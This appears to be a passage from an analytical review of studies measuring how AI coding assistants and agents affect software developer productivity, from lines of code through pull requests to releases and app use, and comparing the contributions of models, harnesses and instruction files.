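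A weak point in METR's argument is that it relies on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, when the first trial showed how badly they can judge its effect. Still, a developer can overestimate AI on every task and be right about which tasks suit it best, which is enough to bias the result. METR adds that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimate can be. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that recent models "cause material acceleration". That seems right about the direction, but the trial can't show how large the speedup is.

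A new design would fix only part of this. If METR assigned each developer to work either always or never with AI, nobody could hold back single tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part. Researchers could also recruit people who don't use agents yet. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave 400 such social scientists access to Claude Code at random. Six months later, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. The control group could also use AI, and the difference in use was modest, with 42% of those given access using AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of those without. The trial is therefore weak evidence of the full effect of agents, and its participants were researchers who write code for their own studies, not software developers.

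### Command-line agents at Microsoft

For professional developers in 2026, the best figures come from Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before that week. Because access wasn't randomized, they had to estimate how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the tools.

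They did this with a synthetic control, a comparison group that a statistical model assembles from other people's data. They randomly split engineers who never used either tool into ten groups and fitted the model to 15 months of daily figures to estimate how the adopters' output moved with that of the groups. They then used the groups' output from January 5 to April 29 to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

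Like difference-in-differences, this method removes the effects of anything that affects everyone, but not of anything specific to the first adopters, such as an unusually busy spring. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, so the model showed no clear gain when there was no rollout. But the check can't detect a difference that first arose in January.

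The gain doesn't look like a novelty effect. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop well within the margin of error. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, where the gain disappeared by the third month.

They also compared weeks in which the same engineer used the tools more or less. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. Part of this difference probably arises because engineers use the tools more when they are busy. In the same kind of comparison, Copilot CLI was associated with a 25% gain and Claude Code with 11%. Engineers may have used the two for different work, or Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's systems better. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot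 CLI, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation.

Multiplying Cui's 1.26 by this 1.24 would not show that AI has raised output by 56% since 2022, because the two estimates cover different people, selected in different ways, and Microsoft's engineers had used several other AI tools in between.

### The average across studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 productivity results from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025. These include the trials by Peng, Google and Cui, and METR's first trial, so the average summarizes much of the same evidence rather than testing it further.

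The studies measured different things, such as minutes and commits, so Maier and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. The pooled effect was 0.33, a third of a standard deviation in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

Maier and colleagues attribute 99% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than to chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimated, AI would slow people down in about a quarter of settings.

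The type of setting accounted for about 36% of the differences. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the suspicion that testing on small, tidy tasks exaggerates the benefit, but the comparison has two flaws.

One reason the figure for companies is low is that weekly output varies so much between developers that even a large percentage gain is small in standard deviations. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers completed 0.86 pull requests a week with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so their 27% gain is an effect size (g) of only about 0.16. Another reason is that Maier and colleagues used commits rather than pull requests where they could, and Cui and colleagues found a smaller rise in commits (14%, not statistically significant). The low figure is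 therefore compatible with a gain that an employer would value.

The other flaw is a high risk of bias, which Maier and colleagues found in all seven laboratory studies. Across all settings, the average effect was 0.08 in studies with a lower risk and 0.50 in the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. There are too few studies to tell how much of the laboratory advantage comes from easy tasks and how much from weak methods.

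The average barely changed as newer studies came in, and Maier and colleagues suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. But a running average is not a sensitive way to detect the effect of better models. Some of the later studies, including METR's, took place in open-source projects, where effects were smallest, and this could hide an improvement in the tools. The search for studies also ended in December 2025, before there were any results from the 2026 agents.

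### What the settings explain

| Study | Setting | Tool date | Measure | Effect with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, one small new program | 2022, autocomplete | Time | 55.8% less |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | Google engineers, one complex task | 2024 | Speed | About 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers in three companies, ordinary work | 2022–2023, autocomplete | Pull requests | 26% more among users |
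| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts in their own mature projects | Early 2025, chat and agent in the editor | Time | 19% more |
| METR, returning developers | 10 of the same experts | From August 2025, newer tools including agents | Time | 18% less (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, new developers | 47 developers, more varied projects | From August 2025, newer tools including agents | Time | 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more) |
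| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early adopters at Microsoft who already had other AI tools | Early 2026, command-line agents | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
| Maier and colleagues | 14 studies in laboratories, companies and open source | Studies from 2022–2025 | Standard deviations | 0.33 better |

Peng's and Cui's results differ mostly because the studies used different settings and measures, and they don't contradict each other. If writing code takes a third of a developer's week and Copilot cuts the time for that part by 55.8%, the week's work takes 81% of the time it used to, and output can rise by 23%. The one-third is an assumption, and few real tasks suit autocomplete as well as Peng's did.

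METR's slowdown is harder to explain this way. The follow-up doesn't support the common explanation that the slowdown occurred because the developers were experts working in large, mature projects. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning experts. The intervals overlap too much to show that the explanation is wrong, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The trials also disagree on the separate question of how much the effect depends on a developer's experience.

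The ten returning developers came from the original sixteen, so the setting can't easily explain the change from 19% more time to 18% less either. The most likely causes are newer tools and more practice with them. The tasks that developers held back would, if anything, make the improvement look smaller than it was.

None of these studies randomly gave 2026 agents to some professional developers and no AI to others. A company that already has autocomplete and chat and is deciding whether to add agents can use Microsoft's 24% as a starting estimate for its keenest users. The average across all its developers will probably be lower, since some will barely use the new tool.

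## Follow the gain from code written to software released

Microsoft's 24% gain was in merged pull requests, and a coding tool may do little to speed up the work between a merge and a release. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through all six layers of their production process and found a far smaller gain in releases than in code.

### How the study measures a gain

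No public list shows who uses which coding tool, so the researchers inferred it from indirect evidence. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them confidential records of Copilot use. Anyone who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 was adopting autocomplete, because Copilot offered nothing else then. Someone who adds a file called CLAUDE.md to a project is almost certainly using Claude Code, which reads that file for instructions. Agents that work alone are identifiable because they open pull requests under a bot's name or on a branch with a distinctive prefix.

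The researchers tracked each adopter and the matched developer from a year earlier for 30 weeks. Their main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30, because people experiment a lot at first. In the first week after adopting a supervised agent, developers' commits rose by 259%, but most of that rise soon disappeared.

The results are averages of individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. Less active developers had the largest percentage gains, so the published figures overstate the growth in total output. They describe the average adopter, who may contribute only occasionally.

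Demirer and colleagues tested how much a busy period at the time of adoption inflates the results by running the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Commits jumped for both and then fell back. In weeks 21 to 30, they were up 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect, and 23% for Docker, which may well make people more productive. Both figures are far below the 109% for supervised agents. The 36% for autocomplete is less certain, because a bias of 14 or 23 points would account for much of it.

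### The gain at each stage

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agent supervised live | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The last column shows what the agents themselves produced, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. It has no figure for releases because these agents cannot publish them.

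The 741% figure is for supervised agents, though some press accounts credit it to agents that work alone. The confusion is understandable because the group behind the figure includes people who had adopted an agent that works alone, but the researchers left out the pull requests that such an agent had opened. Quartz (2026) attributes the figure to "conversational assistants", which sounds like chatbots, which the study doesn't analyse. It also describes both commits and pull requests as code submitted for review, so two very different gains, 140% and 65%, seem to measure the same thing.

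The 140% is a running total of the effects of successive tools. The study's abstract adds autocomplete's 36% to the supervised agents' 109% to get roughly 140% more commits, and agents working alone bring the total to 180%. The widely quoted 30% for releases is likewise the sum of two estimates, 10% and 20%, one for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and the other for people who adopted agents in 2025. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* presents the 30% as a comparison with developers who didn't use AI, but the researchers never observed a group with a gain of that size.

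The 20% average gain for supervised agents is statistically solid (95% confidence interval of about 15% to 25%), but the gain varied widely between products. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code and by about 1% or less among adopters of Codex and of GitHub's supervised agent. There is no separate figure for adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, but they make up about half of the developers behind the average, so their gain must have been well above zero. Different kinds of people choose each product, and the study can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of who uses it.

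Two of the stages are also poor measures of production. "Projects" is the number of different repositories a developer contributed to in a week, so someone who does twice as much work in the same repository shows no gain. The number of releases can also miss a gain. If the online shop publishes a new version every Monday and its developers start finishing twice as many features, each release gives customers twice as many features, but the number of releases stays the same. The 20% may therefore understate the increase in what reaches users.

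The release figures also cover a narrower group of developers. The researchers couldn't calculate a percentage change from zero, so they had to drop everyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption. That left some 3,500 of about 14,000 autocomplete adopters. These are probably more active developers, who gain less at every stage, so comparing them with the full sample would exaggerate the decline. But Demirer and colleagues report that the decline persists when they estimate the effects separately for developers with different levels of activity, so the difference in samples can't fully explain it.

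### Do agents just write wordier code?

If agents merely write more lines of code to do the same job, the 741% was never a real gain, and its disappearance in later stages of development needs no explanation.

Demirer and colleagues accept that wordier code may affect the counts of lines and files, but reply that it doesn't change the number of commits, pull requests or releases. Autocomplete shows the same decline, even though the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Developers might also split their work into smaller commits now that making one takes less effort, but that would inflate the counts at later stages and hide part of the decline. The average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption.

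The reply holds for the later stages. Even without counting lines or files, the gain from supervised agents shrinks from 109% more commits to 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. But the reply doesn't hold for the 741% figure. Before adopting autocomplete, the typical developer in the study changed about 2,200 lines a week, while the average was over 42,000. Nobody types 42,000 lines in a week, so some of the total probably consists of generated files or copied libraries. The 741% is the least reliable number in the study, which makes the fall from 741% to 20% a poor measure of how much of AI's benefit companies waste.

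### The pass-through calculation

To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. Commits need code, but someone also has to decide which changes belong together. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, it multiplies the output of the next by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a stage's output depends on the output of the stage before it. With θ = 0.5, a 1% increase in the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code and human effort can replace each other. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and as σ approaches 0, the scarcer input alone determines the output.

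The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the shop's developers open twice as many pull requests, while their colleagues spend the same hours on review. Then A is 2 and A^ρ is 1/8. Half of 1/8 plus half of 1 is 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so doubling the pull requests raises the number of finished changes by 21%. If pull requests grow without limit, A^ρ falls to 0 and the result is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, which limits the increase in finished changes to 26%.

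That ceiling depends heavily on σ. With θ still at 0.5, it is 26% for σ = 0.25, 100% for σ = 0.5 and 700% for σ = 0.75. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

The 0.5 is only an illustration. The researchers estimated θ and σ from the results for autocomplete, which acts directly only on lines of code. They assumed that each value was the same at every stage, started from autocomplete's 228% gain in lines, and looked for the values that best reproduced the gains at the later stages. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With these values, the formula gives gains of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured).

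With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%, because some of the gain is lost at each of five steps. Autocomplete would already have delivered nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster. Help at a later stage would increase releases much more. For example, 20% more pull requests would raise releases slightly more than twice as many lines of code would.

Supervised agents exceed this limit. Under the formula, they would increase releases by 9% if they only produced more lines of code, but the actual increase was 20%. The gains in files, commits and pull requests are also about three times what the formula gives. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help directly with the later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The limit on autocomplete therefore doesn't apply to all AI coding tools, and the limit should rise as tools take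 over more of the later work.

The estimate of σ is often quoted, but it is weakened by its dependence on the doubtful figure for lines. Autocomplete's gain falls from 228% in lines to 51% in files, by far its largest loss at any step, and this drop is the evidence for strong complements. If the calculation starts from files instead, a σ of 1 and a θ of about 0.65 fit the remaining four gains about as well as the published values do, and a σ of 1 puts no ceiling on the gain. The later stages clearly lose part of the gain, but these data don't establish that they impose a hard limit on it.

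The researchers derived the 0.25 from the shrinking gains of autocomplete, so it summarises that decline and is not separate evidence of its cause. Hyrax (2026) nevertheless calls it the reason that 65% more pull requests did not bring 65% more releases, and adds that the review queue grew faster than reviewers could clear it. The researchers didn't measure a review queue, and for autocomplete, nearly all of the loss occurs before anyone opens a pull request, and so before formal review starts.

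The formula also assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. The researchers make this assumption because they could not solve the version in which people rearrange their time. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more of it reviewing, and more of the gain would then reach released software. Data from inside companies can show whether developers do this in practice.

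### What happened inside 718 companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of about 300 million work events from 700,000 workers at 718 companies, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, and include code, calendar entries and the issues people worked on.

The companies took up AI coding tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer in some than in others. The researchers used this variation in a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing companies that had adopted a tool with those that adopted it later or not at all. The comparison is fair if the timing had little to do with how fast a company was already growing. That is plausible when legal approval delayed adoption, but less so when a company adopted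 agents as part of a wider reorganisation.

Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older autocomplete and chat tools raised them by 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in trackers such as Jira. When an issue is resolved, the team has normally put the change into the live system. They also counted resolved epics, the larger entries that cover a whole feature or project. Both counts rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

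A flat count of issues could hide a real gain if each issue had become larger. The researchers checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and they found no change in the average predicted time. Their measure is therefore more convincing than a count of releases, because releases can become larger without changing the count.

They compare the 12% with the 30% rise in lines of code, but pull requests are a fairer starting point. Pull requests rose 23%, so a 12% rise in output would mean that about half of that gain reached output. The August results are therefore consistent with anything from none of the gain reaching output to about half of it.

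The extra output didn't lead to savings on staff either, as far as the data show. Total employment at these companies didn't change significantly, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only falls of more than 13.8%, so some companies could have produced the same software with, say, a tenth fewer engineers.

Some of the time went into review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Developers were submitting more code, and it may also have been worse, so longer reviews alone don't show which caused the delay.

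Chen and Stratton have since extended their data to August 2026, and their results have changed. Woodruff (2026), a writer on software design, summarises their November 14 revision in the essay *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Using data from 655 companies, Chen and Stratton now estimate that agents increase lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. The last estimate is only borderline significant, but it is above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. Woodruff also reports that the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56%.

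Agents may have improved or users may have become more practised during the five additional months of data, and the set of companies also changed. Either way, "output growth above 12% is ruled out" describes companies up to March 2026 and is not a forecast.

The revision also challenges the assumption that effort is fixed. Woodruff reports that the researchers estimate companies put 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review. Reviews got slower despite this shift. Days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without much reading, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which supports the correction, though bug reports are a poor measure of how often live systems failed.

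The revised paper ends with a projection of how much slow review could limit software output. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, but if review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Both figures depend on all the assumptions in the researchers' model, including how fast coding will improve, so the large gap between them is more informative than either number.

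### Comparing the two studies

| | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Public repositories on GitHub | Mostly private company code |
| Who adopts | A developer | A company |
| Comparison | Similar developer one year earlier | Companies that adopt later or never |
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +109% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
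| Finished work | Releases, +20% | Resolved issues, small rise, at most 12% |

*(Figures for Demirer and colleagues are for supervised agents; those for Chen and Stratton are for agents of any kind.)*

Much of the difference in size comes from who counts as an adopter. Everyone in the GitHub group used the tool, while the company figures also include engineers who never opened it, which makes them similar to the effect of access in the Copilot trials. GitHub's public repositories also contain many hobby projects, in which a developer can go from one commit a week to three without needing a colleague's approval. Because the GitHub figures average each developer's percentage change, those developers count as much as someone who works full time.

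Chen and Stratton's results are therefore the better starting point for a manager who wants to know what a company-wide licence will bring. The GitHub results are closer to the effect on an enthusiastic individual, and may be too high even for that person. Demirer and colleagues disclose that Musolff, one of the three authors, is a paid research consultant for Microsoft, although the finding that most of the extra code never becomes a release is unfavourable to a company that sells coding tools.

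The studies' estimates are closer for pass-through, the share of the gain in pull requests that reaches finished work. Non-users dilute both gains by about the same proportion, so this ratio largely removes the difference in who adopts. For supervised agents on GitHub, the rise in releases is 31% of the rise in pull requests. In the November figures for companies, the rise in resolved issues is 38% of the rise in pull requests. Both ratios come from noisy estimates and their closeness is partly luck, but two studies with different data and definitions of finished work suggest that well under half of the gain in pull requests reaches finished work.

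O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites similar evidence from 28 million runs of automated builds and tests on CircleCI, a service that many software teams use. Activity was very high on developers' branches, while the flow of work on the main codebase was flat or falling. These records don't isolate the effect of AI, so they are weaker evidence than either study.

If a third to two-fifths of Microsoft's 24% gain carried through to finished work, its early adopters would deliver about 8% to 10% more. That estimate is probably too low, because Microsoft counted merged pull requests, which had already passed review, whereas the GitHub study counted every pull request a developer opened. The true figure for such a group is likely between 8% and 24%, which is still a large return on a subscription if the extra work is worth having.

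### From release to use

People may not use the additional software that teams release, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces and measured how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They excluded apps from large platform owners such as Apple and Google.

New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, but have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software whose developers seem to use AI less, showed no acceleration.

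The growth on Apple's store is much larger than the 20% rise in releases per developer. Newcomers may explain the difference. The GitHub analysis included only people who were already writing code before they adopted a tool, and it left out products such as Lovable that let people without programming skills build an app. The app-store growth is a poor guide to how much more a company's existing engineers will ship.

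Total use of new apps didn't grow with their number. The total number of ratings for new iPhone apps and downloads of new Android apps stayed roughly stable between 2024 and 2025, while downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

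One explanation is that the additional apps aren't very good. AI has made apps easier to write, but someone still has to test them, polish them and find out what people want. Another is that customers have limited time, so even good new apps must compete for the same users. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Three months may also be too short for a useful app to find its audience, and ratings are a crude measure of value, since an app that saves a small business ten hours a week may have only one user.

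Most companies build software for existing customers or employees, so they don't depend on strangers discovering it in a store. But they can still release features nobody needs. The shop could check whether customers need the new button by counting how many download their past orders in the three months after it appears.

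## Separate better models from better tooling and practice

Measured gains have grown since 2022. In the GitHub data, commits rose by 36% among people who adopted autocomplete and by 109% among people who adopted supervised agents. Between those two estimates, the models improved, the harness went from an editor plug-in that completed lines to software that runs commands and edits files, and developers had up to three years to get used to AI. If better models explain most of the growth, a company can get further gains by waiting for the next release, but if the harness or the users' skill explains it, the company has to spend its own time.

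Nobody has divided the whole rise among better models, better tooling and better practice. The evidence covers shorter periods and single changes, and the best of it concerns 2025 and 2026.

### The rise after Opus 4.5

Demirer and colleagues found that the gain from Claude Code dipped, then rose above its initial level. Adopters made 186% more commits in their first ten weeks, 140% more in the next ten and 199% more in weeks 21 to 30. Either the developers were learning to use the agent, or the agent was getting better.

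The full sample can't settle this, because people adopted Claude Code at different times, so each week of experience falls on many different dates. The mix of people also changes as experience increases. The data end on December 22, 2025, so only people who adopted by late July can appear in weeks 21 to 30, and these early adopters may be unusually keen.

The researchers therefore looked only at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. They date these adoptions to mid-2025, which fits the general release in May, not the preview in February. Because these developers started at nearly the same time, their weeks of experience correspond to calendar dates and can be matched to Anthropic's model releases. The effect fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 (released on May 22) and Opus 4.1 (August 5) were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came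 out on November 24.

They then did the same for the first people to adopt Copilot's autocomplete in 2022. As far as the researchers know, the model behind it did not change until February 2023, after the study period. These developers also gained months of practice, but the effect for them did not rise after the initial spike.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than learning, drove most of the increase for agents. Practice should have helped gradually through the summer and autumn, and it is hard to see why it would have no effect for months and then help just after a release. The comparison with autocomplete is less persuasive, because directing an agent takes some skill, while accepting or rejecting suggestions takes little learning. A better comparison group would be agent users who stayed on Opus 4.1 after November, but the study has none.

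The most serious alternative explanation for the pattern is a burst of experimentation. Commits tend to rise briefly when developers adopt new tools, and the increases after people adopted Docker or GitHub Pro took roughly five weeks to fade. The data contain only about four weeks of Opus 4.5, so the rise might reflect developers trying out a new model over the holidays rather than the model's lasting quality.

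Ordinary seasonal effects are a weaker explanation, since the study compares each developer with someone in the same week a year earlier. That comparison doesn't control for events specific to late 2025, such as OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The same developers may also have used those models.

The average is also unlikely to have risen because less successful users left. The group is fixed, and weeks without commits count as zeros, so people who gave up would lower the average. A smaller problem is that the data omit code that developers later deleted. They had more time to delete an abandoned experiment from June than one from December, which could slightly exaggerate the rise.

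Anthropic could have improved the harness at the same time. *November Inflection* credits the change in its author's work to Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". Two experiments suggest that harness updates alone do less than one might expect. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept one open model fixed and ran it through 35 successive releases of a harness called Qwen Code, twice on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks. The model solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, ranging from 23% to 39% across releases with no significant trend. Its use of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that vendors charge for) rose by more than 70%.

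Liu and Han ran a similar check on Claude Code itself. Using a release from a year earlier, Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on 45 hard problems. But both experiments measure whether an agent working alone solves a set task. An update that made it easier to run several sessions at once could increase a developer's commits without changing that score.

The model remains the most plausible main cause of the rise, but four weeks of data can't show how much of it lasted.

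### More messages, then harder ones

Data from the code editor Cursor cover a longer period, from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies, conducted with the economist Suproteem Sarkar. Weekly messages per user rose 44% over the period, which included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Messages about complex tasks rose by 68%, compared with 22% for simple ones. Developers first gave the new models more of the kinds of work they were already handing over, then moved on to harder tasks after four to six weeks. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study, at least two months after both releases. Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi suggest that people needed time to discover what the models could do, and companies needed time to rearrange their work.

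That delay makes it harder to treat better models and learning as competing explanations for a gain. If a better model makes a gain possible but people have to change their habits to get it, as may happen, the gain depends on both. The same is true of the imaginary team whose tool and clean code achieved more together than apart.

The 44% is a rise in use, which is weak evidence of a rise in output. A developer might send more messages because the agent is useful, or because it keeps needing correction. The figure also covers the whole period, including the months before the new models, and there is no comparison group that went without them. Cursor sells the tool, so it has an interest in concluding that better models increase demand.

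### One model in several harnesses, several models in one

Benchmarks can separate the effects of the model and the harness more cleanly, because researchers can change one and keep everything else the same. Agents behave differently from run to run, so Liu and Han also reran the same setup for comparison. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from public Python projects, rerunning changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

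Scores also varied more between models than between harnesses. In the minimal harness (mini-SWE-agent), the weakest of the seven models solved 13 to 15 of the 45 tasks and the strongest solved 37. The largest gap between two harnesses with the same model was about 6 tasks.

Other comparisons mostly agree about success rates, with one large exception:

| Comparison | Tasks | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
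|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 45 hard tasks from public projects | 13% of outcomes change, as in a rerun | 26% of outcomes change |
| Agents' Last Exam, cited by Liu and Han | A general benchmark for agents | 4.9 points between five harnesses | 16.8 points between twelve models |
| Dan and colleagues | Longer tasks from public projects | 0.3% of the variation in outcomes | 2.7% of the variation |
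| Vats and Golev | 50 command-line tasks | 0–8 points | 4–10 points |
| HAL, cited by *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | A small set from SWE-bench Verified | 34 to nearly 48 points | Much smaller |

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in three harnesses. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, more than ten times as much as the model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared two models. In both studies, the models were fairly close in strength, which is one reason the model effects look small. Vats and Golev also used only 50 tasks, too few to reliably distinguish most of the differences from zero.

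The exception is *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which argues that the harness often matters more than the model. In its most striking example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-Agent, a harness built for programming, and 34% with another harness, HAL Generalist. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. These results are compatible with those of Liu and Han, who compared three harnesses that developers already use for coding, because the choice between good harnesses can make little difference even if a poorly suited one can halve a model's score.

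Connecting a harness badly to a benchmark can also exaggerate the spread. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one, so the lower score reflected a fault in the test rather than in the harness.

In real projects, bug fixes come one after another, and a mistake in an early fix can spoil later ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) therefore tested agents on chains of successive requests on the same code. Across 58 chains, none of the three fuller harnesses gave any of the four models a higher success rate than the simpler mini-SWE-agent did.

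Some pairs of model and harness are exceptions. With one Qwen model, the harness OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Some developers also train a model on records of work in one harness, which builds part of that harness's contribution into the model. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost as much as 29 points in a different harness.

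Harnesses differ much more in cost. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. The extra spending brought no detectable gain in tasks solved. In Vats and Golev's test, one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. The difference in cost would probably be smaller, because vendors discount text that the model has recently read. In Liu and Han's study, the discounted price was 3% of the full price at one vendor and 29% at another.

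These results suggest that the harness's one large contribution since 2022 was letting models search files, run commands and see the results, none of which autocomplete could do. Mini-SWE-agent provides little more than this, yet strong models do about as well in it as in a full commercial product. Later growth in what agents can do on their own therefore seems to come mainly from the models. The benchmarks don't cover the outer harness that a team builds, such as its tests, or the time people spend supervising.

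### Do instruction files help?

The easiest part of an outer harness to add is an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which can describe the project's layout, commands and conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and the vendors recommend them.

Instruction files did not clearly help agents in the largest controlled test. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. When the agent wrote its own instruction file, the success rate fell by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, though neither change was statistically significant. Costs rose by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance. These files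 did significantly better than the generated ones, but they also raised costs.

The agents acted on the files. They used uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. Such files often describe the project's layout, but these descriptions did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

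*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. OpenAI's Codex redid 124 small pull requests with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, a drop of 28.6%, and produced 16.6% fewer output tokens.

The two studies don't conflict about success, because Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct. They only checked a sample of 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt. The studies' efficiency results differ, partly because of the measures used. Most of an agent's tokens are text it reads, and the median total token count in Lulla's study was about 1% higher with the file, even though the runs were faster. The tasks in that study were also small, with at most 100 changed lines.

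*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) offers another explanation. Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, three times under each condition, and again found no measurable effect on success. Tasks that were borderline for one agent were often trivial or hopeless for the other. Since a file can only change the result of a borderline task, studies with different agents might reach different conclusions. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't explain the earlier conflict well. Khatri describes Gloaguen's agents as belonging to the Claude family, but that study also included Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model Lulla used. With the developers' files, that agent's average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, though with wide margins of error.

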